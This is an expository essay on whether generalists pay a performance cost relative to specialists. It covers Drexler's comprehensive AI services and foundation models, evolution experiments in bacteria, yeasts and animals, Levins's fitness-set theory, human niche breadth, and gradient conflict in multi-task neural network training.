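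In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought many tasks don't split neatly between separate services. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went along. He couldn't see how a service that understood ideas would pass such an impression to a service that wrote essays.

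Ngo also observed that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, combining those services in one system would probably be more efficient, especially if the system could pick up new tasks without retraining. That system might well have specialized parts, as a brain does. Ngo objected to making people define each part's job and how the parts connect, because he expected training to find better arrangements. He added that any system coordinating the services would need a broad understanding of the world, which makes it much like the general agent Drexler hoped to do without.

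### A shared base for many services

Developers have since combined the two designs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay, keeps much of Drexler's model but adds foundation models, which supply a shared base for specialized services. Its author considers Drexler's omission of them understandable, because his report came out only months after fine-tuning became popular for language models and shortly before OpenAI's GPT-2.

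Adapting one shared base model to many tasks can cost less than training a separate model for each. Suppose that training a capable model costs $100 million and adapting it to one task costs $1 million. Fifty services would cost $5 billion if a developer trained a model from scratch for each, but $150 million if they all used the same base. Once the base exists, each new service costs only $1 million, so AI could spread quickly from one field to the next. The saving is smaller for tasks that a much cheaper model could learn without the base.

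Readers of the essay argued about whether the result is one AI or many. One commenter considered GPT-4 closer to a single agent than to Drexler's economy of separate services, because its copies had the same memories and largely the same values, and because three big labs with three big models led the field. The essayist replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service whose copies did not coordinate toward long-term goals. He also thought that pressure to specialize could still produce a modular economy, just as people with general abilities specialize in their work.

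For human competitors, it may matter less how many AIs there are than whether one company owns them all.

### The points in dispute

Writers disagree about whether breadth must reduce peak performance. Kelly and Hoel treat this trade-off as a rule for anything that evolves or that people build. Kaura accepts it only at the frontier, and Drexler's services avoid much of it because each one stays narrow. The trade-off is easiest to test in organisms, because biologists can let populations evolve in one environment or in several and then compare them.

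Even if breadth always reduces peak performance, the loss may be small in a neural network, depending on how much skill carries over from one job to another. If skill in both law and chemistry is mostly reading, planning and checking one's work, as Ngo's point about shared faculties suggests, a single network should lose little by learning both. If most of the skill is specific to each field, the network should lose more, as Kelly's comparison to a Swiss Army knife suggests.

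Scale makes up for the performance lost to breadth only if the general model's developer can outspend the specialists. That seems likely in many fields, because a model that serves fifty markets can recover training costs that no single market would cover. But in a field as large as software, a specialist might match the spending.

A developer who can cheaply make a specialized variant of a general model can sell that variant instead of accepting the generalist's weaker performance. Outside specialists would then keep an advantage only where adaptation is expensive or depends on data only they hold.

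Hoel imagines a general AI competing with specialist AIs, while Kaura mostly imagines it competing with people. A loss of performance that hardly matters against people could lead customers to leave a general model for a competitor's specialized variant of the same base model.

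## Whether generalist organisms do worse in each environment

Ecologists have long used the proverb that a jack of all trades is master of none to explain why specialist species exist. In their 2020 article *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion*, Bono, Draghi and Turner credit the idea to Robert MacArthur's 1972 book *Geographical Ecology*. A species that can eat many foods or live in many places has an obvious advantage. If that breadth had no drawback, generalists should have displaced specialists long ago. Specialists are still common, so generalists presumably have some disadvantage.

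The explanation usually proposed is antagonistic pleiotropy, the genetic form of conflict. The main alternative is *mutation accumulation*, an extreme case of neglect in which mutations destroy an ability the population no longer uses.

Either process can turn a generalist into a specialist, but only antagonistic pleiotropy lowers a generalist's peak performance. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, a population that kept its old abilities would have to give up some of its gains in the new environment, whereas under mutation accumulation it could have kept them with little effect on those gains.

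### Trade-off or disuse

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988. Twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* have since lived in flasks where glucose is almost the only food they can use. After 20,000 generations, their competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%. Vaughn Cooper and Lenski then measured how actively the bacteria respired on other foods. Many populations showed the same steep declines, which came early, when fitness on glucose was rising fastest. Random decay should be slow and differ between populations, so the declines looked like antagonistic pleiotropy.

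In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) measured growth instead of respiration and came to the opposite conclusion. The respiration test had a serious flaw, since it indicated that the bacteria had become worse at using glucose, the food they had spent decades adapting to.

Leiby and Marx also compared ordinary populations with *mutators*, whose faulty DNA repair can raise their mutation rate about 100-fold. If disuse causes the losses, mutators should lose far more. The table shows the number of pairings of a bacterial strain with a food in which the strain grew faster or slower than its ancestor. Two of the rows were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

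| Strains | Faster than ancestor | Slower than ancestor | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mutators, 20,000 generations | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| Mutators, 20,000 generations | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Non-mutators, 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| Mutators, 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 | 75% |

After 50,000 generations, the ordinary strains still grew faster than their ancestor on most of the foods tested, even though Leiby and Marx had chosen mainly foods on which the respiration test showed losses. All the populations had adapted to glucose, so if that adaptation generally impaired growth on other foods, it should have affected the ordinary strains about as much as the mutators.

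A test at a lower temperature also pointed to decay. Random mutations tend to make proteins less stable, and cooler conditions can partly compensate. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, growth returned in 35 of the 61 cases where mutators had completely lost the ability to grow on a food. Among ordinary strains, it returned in only 6 of 23 cases.

Antagonistic pleiotropy does occur in these bacteria. For example, every population lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on. It may also matter more in other settings. Leiby and Marx note that bacteria with several foods, or one scarce food, can split into specialists within tens or hundreds of generations, apparently because of trade-offs.

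*Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* reports a more direct check, which tested the mutations themselves. Few mutations that helped *E. coli* on one carbon source harmed it on another. The researchers treated any change in growth below 5% as no change, so they could have missed small harms. They also tested only the use of carbon sources, and a mutation that speeds growth might still weaken resistance to heat or poison.

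### Bacteria raised on two sugars

Lenski's populations are specialists, so they can't show how a generalist would have done on glucose. Satterwhite and Tim Cooper (2015) compared specialists with generalists in *Constraints on adaptation of Escherichia coli to mixed-resource environments increase over time*. They let some populations of *E. coli* evolve on glucose alone, others on lactose alone, and others on various combinations of the two. After 6,000 generations, all the populations were fitter on both sugars than their ancestor.

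For the first 4,000 generations, most of the generalists improved on each sugar as quickly as that sugar's specialists. From generation 5,000 onward, all the generalists did worse than the specialists. *Experimental Evolution with Escherichia coli in Diverse Resource Environments* (2013), a thesis on the same question, compares the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of each generalist's fitness on the two sugars with that of the specialists, each measured on its own sugar. The generalists matched the specialists until generation 4,000, but were behind at 5,000 and further behind at 6,000.

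This is close to a matched comparison, since both groups had the same ancestor and the same number of generations. It also fits the idea of a performance frontier. The generalists kept up with the specialists while there was still plenty of room to improve and fell behind later, so a shorter experiment would have found no disadvantage.

The thesis concludes that generalists' lower performance is "ultimately unavoidable", but 6,000 generations of evolution on two sugars aren't enough to establish that. The specialists might run out of useful mutations first, and the generalists could then catch up.

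Population size also affects the result. In *Larger bacterial populations evolve heavier fitness trade-offs and undergo greater ecological specialization*, Chavhan, Malusare and Dey (2020) evolved six large and six small populations of *E. coli* on galactose, a sugar, and another six of each on thymidine, a component of DNA. They then tested all 24 populations on four foods. The large populations adapted better to their own food but became worse at using others. A likely reason is that larger populations produce more mutations and so find more of the rare ones with big benefits, which may also have bigger side effects.

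This is consistent with Whitlock's argument that a large population helps a generalist. The bacteria in this experiment each had only one food, so nothing selected against mutations that were harmful on other foods. The result also means that experiments on small populations can underestimate how far specialists will diverge.

### Water fleas, yeasts and wild microbes

Other researchers compare organisms that already exist. Palaima and Spitze (2004), in *Is a jack-of-all-temperatures a master of none?*, raised 29 genotypes of the water flea *Daphnia pulicaria* at seven temperatures. They used the animals' age at reproduction and clutch size to estimate how fast each genotype would multiply at each temperature. Plotting that rate against temperature gives a *tolerance curve*, which is wide for a generalist and tall for a genotype that multiplies fast at its best temperature.

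The areas under the genotypes' curves differed significantly, and height and width had only a weak negative correlation. Some genotypes were "winners" at most temperatures and others were "losers". This is evidence against a strict trade-off, in which every curve would have the same area and a curve twice as wide would be about half as tall. But, as in the Y-model, differences in overall vigor could conceal a milder trade-off.

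*Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts* (Opulente, LaBella et al., *Science*, 2024) is the largest survey of this kind. It compared the genomes, diets and habitats of more than 1,000 yeast species. According to *These jacks-of-all-trades are masters, too* (Hubbuch, 2024), the University of Wisconsin–Madison's account of the work, the generalists grew better than the specialists on the carbon sources they could use. The generalists could also use more nitrogen sources. Genetic differences explained the breadth of the yeasts' diets much better than habitat did, and generalists and specialists were found in the same soils and on the same flowers.

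Chris Todd Hittinger, one of the study's leaders, said that the result "really, really surprised us". He also cautioned that laboratory growth tests can't reproduce conditions in soil, bark or an insect's gut. The species aren't closely matched either, because they have evolved separately for a very long time and some may simply be more vigorous than others. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that breadth always comes with a large loss of performance, at least for yeast diets.

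Von Meijenfeldt, Hogeweg and Dutilh (2023), in *A social niche breadth score reveals niche range strategies*, looked at microbes where they live, using genetic data from 22,518 samples of soil, water, animal guts and other habitats. They avoided having to define a habitat by treating the surrounding community of microbes as a microbe's environment. They ranked the microbes in each sample by abundance and compared every pair of samples:

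dissimilarity = 0.5 − ρ/2,

where ρ is the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 0 and unrelated ones give 0.5. A microbe's niche breadth is the average dissimilarity between the samples that contain it. The genus *Phyllobacterium* occurs in 226 samples but scores only 0.03, because its communities are nearly all alike. *Aminobacter* occurs in just five very different samples and scores 0.56.

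Contrary to the proverb, genera with broader niches were also more abundant in their local communities in most habitats. Specialists were more stable, while some generalists came to dominate a community more or less by chance. Exceptions included communities on corals and seagrasses, and the ocean bacterium *Prochlorococcus*, a specialist that is among the most abundant organisms on Earth.

A genus can look like a generalist because it contains many specialists. *Prevotella*, for example, scores as a fairly broad genus, but its species are relatively specialized. Abundance is also only an indirect measure of how well a microbe performs. A microbe might be common because it can arrive from many places. The survey is therefore weaker evidence against a cost of breadth than the yeast study, which measured growth directly.

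### How a generalist can avoid the cost

Biologists use the term *no-cost generalism* for cases in which a generalist does as well as a specialist in an environment they share. Bono and colleagues report an example in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Most of the mutations that let φ6 infect a new host species reduced its growth on its usual host, but a few had almost no effect on that growth or even improved it. One such mutation is enough for no-cost generalism to evolve, because selection can spread it through the population. A generalist that starts with a mutation that reduces its growth may also acquire a second one that restores it.

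Remold's *Understanding specialism when the jack of all trades can be the master* (2012) sets out which genetic mechanisms can both produce generalists that match specialists in every environment and explain why specialists survive. *Pleiotropy* means that one mutation has effects in several environments. In *sign* pleiotropy, also called antagonistic pleiotropy, the mutation helps in one environment and harms in another. In *magnitude* pleiotropy, its effect varies in size but not in direction. *Epistasis* means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations the organism carries.

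Without epistasis, neither kind of pleiotropy explains both why no-cost generalists exist and why specialists persist. If every mutation that helps growth on glucose harms growth on lactose, nothing can be best on both, so no-cost generalists cannot exist. If mutations differ only in how much they help on each sugar, a generalist can collect all the useful ones and should eventually replace the specialists. Remold concludes that pleiotropy combined with epistasis can account for both facts.

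| Mutations carried | Growth on glucose | Growth on lactose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| P | 110 | 85 | 97.5 |
| Q | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| P and Q | 110 | 110 | 110 |

A bacterium with both mutations is a no-cost generalist, because it grows as well on glucose as any specialist. But a population that relies equally on the two sugars will rarely acquire both, since either mutation on its own lowers its average growth. A population that lives only on glucose acquires P immediately but then gains nothing from Q, so it remains a specialist.

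### Why specialists survive

If generalists can do as well as specialists in each environment, something else must keep them from taking over. Hubbuch mentions one possibility, the random loss of genes. A yeast that happens to live on one food for a long time can lose the genes for using other foods without harm, so generalists may keep giving rise to new specialists.

A second explanation depends on organisms choosing where to live. Visher and Boots describe a model by the biologist James Fry in which a mutation helps greatly in one environment and little or not at all in others. Organisms that carry it do best by seeking out the environment where it helps most. They become specialists even though the mutation leaves them no worse off than their ancestor in any environment.

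Bono and colleagues propose that generalists pay in *evolvability*, the capacity to produce useful variation and so adapt. A generalist may be as good as the specialist today but improve more slowly. Suppose a mutation raises reproduction by a fraction s in one environment and has no effect elsewhere. A specialist in that environment gets the full advantage s. A generalist that does only a fraction q of its reproducing there gets qs. Most mutations die out by chance while they are still rare, and a beneficial one escapes this with a probability of about twice its advantage. If M such mutations arise in the population per generation, the number that take hold per generation is about

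2Mqs.

A generalist that divides its time equally between two environments therefore adapts to the demands specific to each half as fast as a specialist in a population of the same size. Bono and colleagues add that a generalist may also have fewer useful mutations, because a mutation that helps in one environment but harms in another is no longer clearly beneficial.

Slow adaptation leaves a *lag load*, the gap between a population's average fitness and that of the best possible genotype. In a fixed environment, a generalist whose only disadvantage is slower adaptation will catch up once the specialist runs out of improvements. But a generalist parasite whose hosts keep evolving new defenses may never catch up.

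*Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* (Draghi, 2021) uses simulations to show that slower improvement in one environment can produce specialists even without such an arms race. In Draghi's model, 10,000 organisms meet a common environment A 75% of the time and a rare environment B 25% of the time. Separate genes control performance in each, so there is no trade-off. He estimates that a useful mutation for A escapes early loss about once every 400 generations. The formula above gives nearly 1,200 generations for B. Where genes don't recombine, the gap widens even more, because lineages with improvements for B lose out to lineages with larger advantages in A.

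The organisms can also evolve to reject B and keep searching, with a probability c of dying each time they do. If p is the chance of meeting B, and w_A and w_B are the organism's fitness in the two environments, rejecting B pays when

(1 − c)(1 − p)w_A > (1 − p(1 − c))w_B.

With p = 0.25 and a 10% risk of death, an organism should refuse B once it is only about 15% fitter in A. Once a population refuses B, selection stops maintaining its performance there. Draghi found that populations could become trapped as specialists in this way, even though a generalist that mastered both environments would have outcompeted them.

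The experimental support is more limited. In one study that Bono and colleagues review, researchers exposed specialist φ6 viruses, and descendants that had already broadened their host range, to another new host. The specialists could gain the ability to infect it through any of at least nine mutations in several genes, but the generalists could do so through only one or two in a single gene. This doesn't show that the generalists adapted more slowly, but another φ6 study found that specialists improved faster than generalists on the usual host when that host and another were both present.

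Lenski's bacteria show that an early mutation can limit later progress. Two lineages that were less fit than their rivals at generation 500 had overtaken them 883 generations later, because the rivals' early mutations had blocked a way to improve further. But all of these lineages lived on glucose, so breadth played no part. The hypothesis also fits the yeast study *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, in which generalists lagged under copper stress despite no sign of a trade-off there. Bono and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had tested the hypothesis directly.

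The two-sugar experiment comes close to a test, but its result is ambiguous. Weaker selection should have slowed the generalists from the start, yet most kept pace for 4,000 generations. They could have done so if the early mutations helped on both sugars, which is plausible because even the specialists improved on the sugar they never encountered. Once those shared improvements ran out, the generalists would have needed separate ones for each sugar and fallen behind. Or the later mutations may have helped on one sugar and hurt on the other, as the proverb implies. To find out, someone would have to put the mutations into the ancestor one at a time and measure its growth on both sugars.

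## When changing environments favor generalist organisms

A generalist that does worse than a specialist in a good year can still leave more descendants over many years if conditions keep changing. In the 1960s, the ecologist Richard Levins worked out that this depends on how much fitness the generalist gives up and on whether organisms experience the variation within one lifetime or from one generation to the next.

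### Levins's theory

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, plots organisms' fitness in one environment against their fitness in another, as in the performance frontier chart. He calls the points for all the available types the *fitness set*. If the environments differ little relative to the range of conditions an individual can tolerate, the edge of the set bulges outward, and an intermediate type does nearly as well in each environment as that environment's specialist. As the environments grow more different, the edge bends inward and the intermediate type does poorly in both.

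The other part of the theory is the *grain* of the environment. In a fine-grained environment, each individual meets many patches of both kinds during its life, like a bird that feeds in two kinds of tree. These differences average out over its lifetime. In a coarse-grained environment, an individual spends the important part of its life in one kind of patch, like a caterpillar that hatches on one tree and stays there, and it is uncertain which kind its offspring will meet.

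Let W₁ and W₂ be a type's fitness in the two environments, and p the share of the first. In a fine-grained environment that is stable over time, the population grows each generation by a factor of

pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂,

which is the arithmetic mean. If the whole environment changes between generations, growth multiplies, and the long-run factor per generation is the geometric mean,

W₁^p × W₂^(1−p).

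### A worked example

Suppose a specialist leaves 2.0 surviving offspring in environment A and 0.5 in environment B, while a generalist leaves 1.2 in both. If A and B alternate, 100 specialists become 200 and then 100 again, so their long-run growth factor is √(2.0 × 0.5) = 1.0. The generalists grow by a factor of 1.2 each generation, so 100 of them become about 619 after ten.

Now suppose that A and B lie side by side, each covering half the ground, and offspring scatter at random. The specialist's average is (2.0 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, so it narrowly beats the generalist. The lead compounds, so after ten generations there are about 931 specialists and 619 generalists.

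| Generalist's fitness in both A and B | Winner when A and B lie side by side | Winner when A and B alternate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Specialist | Specialist |
| 1.2 | Specialist | Generalist |
| 1.3 | Generalist | Generalist |

The geometric mean applies when every member of a lineage faces the same conditions in each generation. A bad generation then shrinks the whole lineage, and a fitness of zero in B would wipe out the specialist however well it did in A. A plant whose seeds can lie dormant through a bad year avoids some of this loss.

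The arithmetic mean applies only if neither place fills up and success in one can make up for failure in the other, which requires the offspring from both places to mix and spread out again. If A and B each contribute a fixed number of survivors to the next generation, specialists gain less from success in A once they are common, because they compete mostly with one another there. With the numbers above, the two types then coexist, and the population settles at about 11% specialists.

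The arithmetic rule can also fail for variation within a single lifetime, because good conditions later can't make up for every earlier loss. A bird that finds little food in one tree can eat more in the next, but an animal that dies of heat at noon can't benefit from a cooler evening.

The example so far leaves out a specialist in B, with fitness 0.5 in A and 2.0 in B. An equal mix of the two specialists would average 1.25 in either environment, which beats the generalist's 1.2. Levins therefore concluded that when the edge of the fitness set bends inward, change over time favors *polymorphism*, a mixture of specialized types, over a single intermediate type. But this advantage lasts only if something restores the mixture every generation, such as parents that each produce both types. If the two specialists breed true, each has a long-run growth factor of only 1.0, and the generalist overtakes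 them.

In another of Levins's models, a population has a fixed total of fitness to divide among the conditions it might meet. If condition A occurs in 70% of generations and condition B in the rest, the population does best by putting 70% of the total into A and 30% into B. If A instead covers 70% of the ground and each individual ranges over all of it, the population should put everything into A. Levins knew that each model was unrealistic, but he trusted the conclusion because different models agreed on it. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Both models, though, assume that breadth lowers peak performance. Palaima and Spitze's water fleas violated one such assumption, the fixed total.

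Similarly, in disease models that Visher and Boots review, more transmission between different kinds of host favors generalist pathogens, even when being able to infect several kinds has disadvantages. This transmission makes a pathogen's offspring more likely to land in a host unlike the one they came from.

### Experiments with changing temperatures

Biologists can test the theory by keeping populations in constant or variable conditions for many generations. Rees Kassen reviewed such experiments in 2002 and found that they broadly supported the theory. Specialists tended to evolve in constant conditions and generalists in variable ones. Later experiments on temperature have had more mixed results.

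One of them, *Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists in experimental populations* (2014), followed 20 populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* for three years. Some lived at constant temperatures, some in environments that varied from place to place, and some in environments that varied over time. The researchers measured the flies' fecundity at eight temperatures. Variation over time produced generalists, as the researchers had expected, and these flies were more fecund than the others at every temperature. The researchers had also expected variation in space to produce generalists and constant conditions to produce specialists, but neither happened.

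This fits Levins's view that variation over time favors breadth more strongly than variation in space. It doesn't fit the trade-off in his models, because the generalists gave up nothing the researchers could measure. If each constant temperature had favored its own specialists, the flies that evolved at that temperature should at least have been the most fecund there.

*Developmental plasticity evolved according to specialist–generalist trade-offs in experimental populations* (Le Vinh Thuy, VandenBrooks and Angilletta, 2016) did find the expected pattern in the same species. Populations kept at a steady 16°C produced flies that did best if they both grew up and took the test at 16°C, and the same pattern held for populations kept at 25°C. Flies that had evolved under fluctuating temperatures could develop to perform well at either one, but each fly performed well only at the temperature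 it had grown up at.

The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. Condon, Acharya and colleagues (2015), in *Indirect selection of thermal tolerance during experimental evolution of Drosophila melanogaster*, suggest that trade-offs may appear only near the limits of the temperatures flies can tolerate. Adaptation to the laboratory can also hide the effect of temperature. In *A striking mismatch between genomic and phenotypic selection responses*, flies that evolved at a constant 23°C gained about as much fitness as flies that evolved at temperatures fluctuating between 18°C and 28°C. Both groups also had to adapt to crowding among larvae and to laboratory food, and those shared pressures may have produced most of the gain.

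Experiments with bacteria give clearer support for generalists. Ketola, Mikonranta and colleagues (2013), in *Fluctuating temperature leads to evolution of thermal generalism*, grew *Serratia marcescens*, which can infect people and animals, either at a constant 31°C or at temperatures that varied daily between 24°C and 38°C with the same mean. The bacteria from the fluctuating treatment grew better across a range of temperatures. They also had an advantage in environments new to both groups, including some with viruses that attack bacteria. But they became less invasive and less virulent, according to *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, a review of selection experiments. The review also reports that the single-celled *Paramecium caudatum*, after evolving under random daily changes between high and low temperatures, did at least as well at each temperature as the specialists for it.

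Rapid change may produce a narrower skill, the ability to cope with fluctuations without necessarily performing better in each condition separately. In *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria*, Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues (2018) let each species evolve either at a constant 30°C or under rapid alternation between 20°C and 40°C. Overall, the bacteria from the alternating treatment gave higher yields when temperatures fluctuated.

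Competitors can also limit how well a population adapts to change. *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity* describes two viruses that infect bacteria, one of which at first grew very poorly at 42°C. Switching the temperature between 37°C and 42°C selected for generalists when each virus evolved alone. When the two evolved together, competition limited their adaptation to the changing temperature. Levins's averages describe each type's growth without competitors, so they can overstate how readily a generalist will evolve when competitors are present.

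### Fish that moved onto land

An organism that can change its body or behavior to suit its current environment has *plasticity*, and it may avoid the trade-off entirely. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* describes simulated organisms that meet ten environmental states in a lifetime and can change instantly and without penalty. They evolved to match the best possible trait value in every state in fewer than 3,000 generations. In real organisms, plasticity usually has some drawback, and some organisms lose it when they settle in one place.

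In *Crossing extreme habitat boundaries*, Ord and Hundt (2022) studied this in blennies, a family of small fish. Most blennies live in water, some are amphibious, and a few spend their entire juvenile and adult lives on rocks that the waves keep wet. Ord and Hundt examined the gut contents of fish from 118 species and scored how much time 36 species spent out of water. They used a family tree of the species to estimate how diet, teeth and body size had evolved.

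Of those species, 30 weren't fully terrestrial, and among them the fish with more varied diets tended to spend more time on land. Amphibious species with broader diets also varied more in how readily they left the water. The six terrestrial species, by contrast, ate almost nothing but detritus, had the longest and most numerous teeth, and showed little or no plasticity. Ord and Hundt conclude that breadth helped blennies reach land and that selection then removed it. A blenny has to breathe through moist gills and skin, so it can live only in a narrow strip, and a body suited to moving over rocks swims poorly.

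The evidence for how blennies moved onto land is weaker than the evidence for how they changed afterwards. Statistical models that included diet breadth fitted the data only slightly better than models without it, and the analysis of plasticity covered just 22 species. Ord and Hundt also use today's amphibious blennies as a guide to what the ancestors of terrestrial blennies were like, although the amphibious species are not those ancestors. Blennies had earlier moved from deeper water into the zone between the tides seven times, and diet breadth had no clear link to those moves, so breadth was not a general requirement for entering a new habitat.

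Visher and Boots report a similar pattern in pathogens. A host that no specialist yet infects can favor generalists, but probably only until a specialist evolves to infect it.

### Specialists in a disturbed world

Specialization is riskier when a habitat changes quickly. A 2011 review by Joanne Clavel, Romain Julliard and Vincent Devictor argued that human changes to habitats were causing specialist species to decline worldwide, with generalists often replacing them. Ord and Hundt cite work linking specialized diets in animals to a higher risk of extinction, and Visher and Boots note that specialist lineages have died out more often over long periods.

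Fossils suggest that such losses can reverse. *Global climate changes drive ecological specialization of mammal faunas* traces rodents in Spain and Portugal over several million years. The share of species that were specialists shrank as the climate cooled and became more seasonal during the Pliocene, which ended about 2.6 million years ago. After the first ice ages, their share gradually recovered, and in the last 12,000 years it has been close to its early Pliocene level. This recovery was far slower than the rate at which people now change habitats.

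A generalist can survive these changes if it has another food or habitat to fall back on. It doesn't have to be better than the lost specialist at anything the specialist did.

### Humans as a generalist specialist

The archaeologists Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart proposed in 2018 that *Homo sapiens* is a "generalist specialist". The species lives in deserts, rainforests, high mountains and the Arctic, but particular populations specialize in the food and conditions of one place. They argued that this combination set our species apart from other human species. Because people learn most of the skills they need, their descendants can take up a different way of life without genetic change.

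Some archaeological evidence fits the idea. *Specialized rainforest hunting by Homo sapiens ~45,000 years ago* describes Fa-Hien Lena, a cave in Sri Lanka whose occupants hunted mostly monkeys, giant squirrels and other tree-dwelling animals. They did so until about 4,000 years ago, even though overhunting easily wipes out such prey. Modern rainforest foragers with rifles and wire snares almost never concentrate on tree-dwelling animals as heavily. At the Niah Caves in Borneo, people also hunted primates but relied mainly on large hoofed animals. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* combines archaeological site locations with reconstructions of past climate to estimate that, from about 70,000 years ago, people in Africa began to live in a much wider range of conditions, especially in the west, center and north.

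It is less clear whether this made *Homo sapiens* unique. *Climate effects on archaic human habitats and species successions* describes *Homo erectus* as a "flexible generalist" that lived in many environments for more than a million years. *Ecology of a widespread large omnivore, Homo sapiens* points out that the diets of other human species also varied by place and time, as the diets of other large omnivores do. But it reports a difference in Europe, where Neanderthals got most of their protein from larger plant-eaters while comparable groups of *Homo sapiens* ate a wider variety of smaller animals and fish.

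The label is also hard to test, because a site with many kinds of prey can count as evidence of generalism and a site with few as evidence of local specialization. A narrow diet doesn't show that people could no longer live another way, as seems to be true of the terrestrial blennies. The idea would have stronger support if archaeologists found that groups of *Homo erectus* lived much the same way across very different habitats, while groups of *Homo sapiens* developed distinct tools and hunting methods for each.

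## How tasks help or hinder each other inside one neural network

Machine learning researchers can test for conflict between tasks more directly than biologists can. At any training step, they can compute each task's gradient and check whether these gradients would move the shared parameters in compatible directions.

### Shared features

The early and middle layers of a neural network compute *features*, intermediate quantities such as whether a word is a plural noun, and the last layers use them to produce an answer. When one network handles several tasks, the tasks commonly share most layers, and each has its own small output layer. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) explains that this sharing is meant to let every task's examples help train the shared features, which in effect gives each task more data.

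When two tasks need the same feature, the one with fewer examples gains more from training them together. If one task has a million examples and the other has 10,000, joint training gives the small task about 100 times as much practice on the feature and the large task only 1% more. We should therefore expect transfer to run mostly from large fields to small ones. Longpre and colleagues found this pattern in languages. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it lost the most from multilingual training. Across all the pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much help it got in return.

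### When gradients conflict

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) calls two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means that they point more than 90 degrees apart. Let g₁ and g₂ be the directions that most quickly reduce the loss (the measured error) on tasks 1 and 2. A small step along g₁ + g₂ reduces the loss on task 1 at a rate of

g₁ · (g₁ + g₂) = |g₁|² + |g₁||g₂| cos φ,

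where φ is the angle between them. If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine is −0.6, the rate is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Each task still improves, but at 40% of the rate it would reach alone. The table gives the rates for other cases, where a negative number means that the task gets worse.

| Length of g₁ | Length of g₂ | Cosine | Task 1's progress relative to training alone | Task 2's progress relative to training alone |
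|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the two gradients point in opposite directions and task 2's is three times as long, so task 1 gets worse twice as fast as it would have improved alone. A joint step also needs examples from both tasks, so it takes about twice as much computation as a step on one. For two gradients of equal length, the cosine therefore plays the same role as the transfer fraction t in the toy model.

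A task's influence on training often has little to do with how much the task matters. *WePM* (2026) attributes this influence to the natural size of the task's gradient, the weight the developer gives it and how often its examples appear. A task can therefore dominate just because its dataset is larger. According to *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026), the other tasks may then stop improving or even get worse.

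Counting how often two tasks' gradients conflict can exaggerate the problem. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found that the gradients for writing reports and for meeting clinical constraints had a negative cosine 53.8% of the time, and took this to confirm an intrinsic conflict. But two unrelated gradients would also have a negative cosine about half the time, usually one close to zero, so the size of the cosine matters more than its sign.

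### Whether repairing the conflict helps

The best-known repair, PCGrad, comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other and then adds what remains. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) writes out the rule:

g₁ becomes g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂, and likewise for g₂.

If two tasks have unit gradients g₁ and g₂ with a cosine of −0.6, PCGrad changes g₁ to g₁ + 0.6g₂ and g₂ to g₂ + 0.6g₁. Their sum is 1.6(g₁ + g₂), which is the ordinary update with a larger step. If g₂ is three times as long, the sum is 2.8g₁ + 1.2g₂. Task 1 then improves, whereas the ordinary update would make it worse, but a developer could get the same direction by weighting the tasks 70% and 30%. If the gradients point in opposite directions, PCGrad reduces both to zero and the shared parameters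 stop changing.

The repair thus chooses new task weights at each step, and the question is whether this works better than using tuned, fixed weights. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* reported substantially faster learning. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared PCGrad and several similar methods with plain training on translation from English into French and Chinese. They traced a trade-off curve by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. Every method's results fell on that curve, not beyond it. In most runs, the weights the methods chose barely changed during training.

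Translation into French and Romanian gave a different result. French had about 41 million training examples and Romanian had 610,000. On new sentences, one fixed mix of the two tasks, close to 30:70, was best for both languages, so there was no trade-off. The repair methods weighted the tasks nearly equally and did worse.

Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier papers could have found gains that weren't there. Results depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They varied six to seven times as much across just three learning rates as across reruns of the same settings with different random starts. A new method can therefore look better because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the method they compared it with.

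*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion with even simpler training, which added the losses together and used standard techniques against overfitting and instability. This matched or beat the complex methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Recon* (2023) found that altering gradients reduced the number of conflicts only slightly, and in some cases increased it. Its method instead finds the parameters where the tasks conflict most and gives each task its own copy of them.

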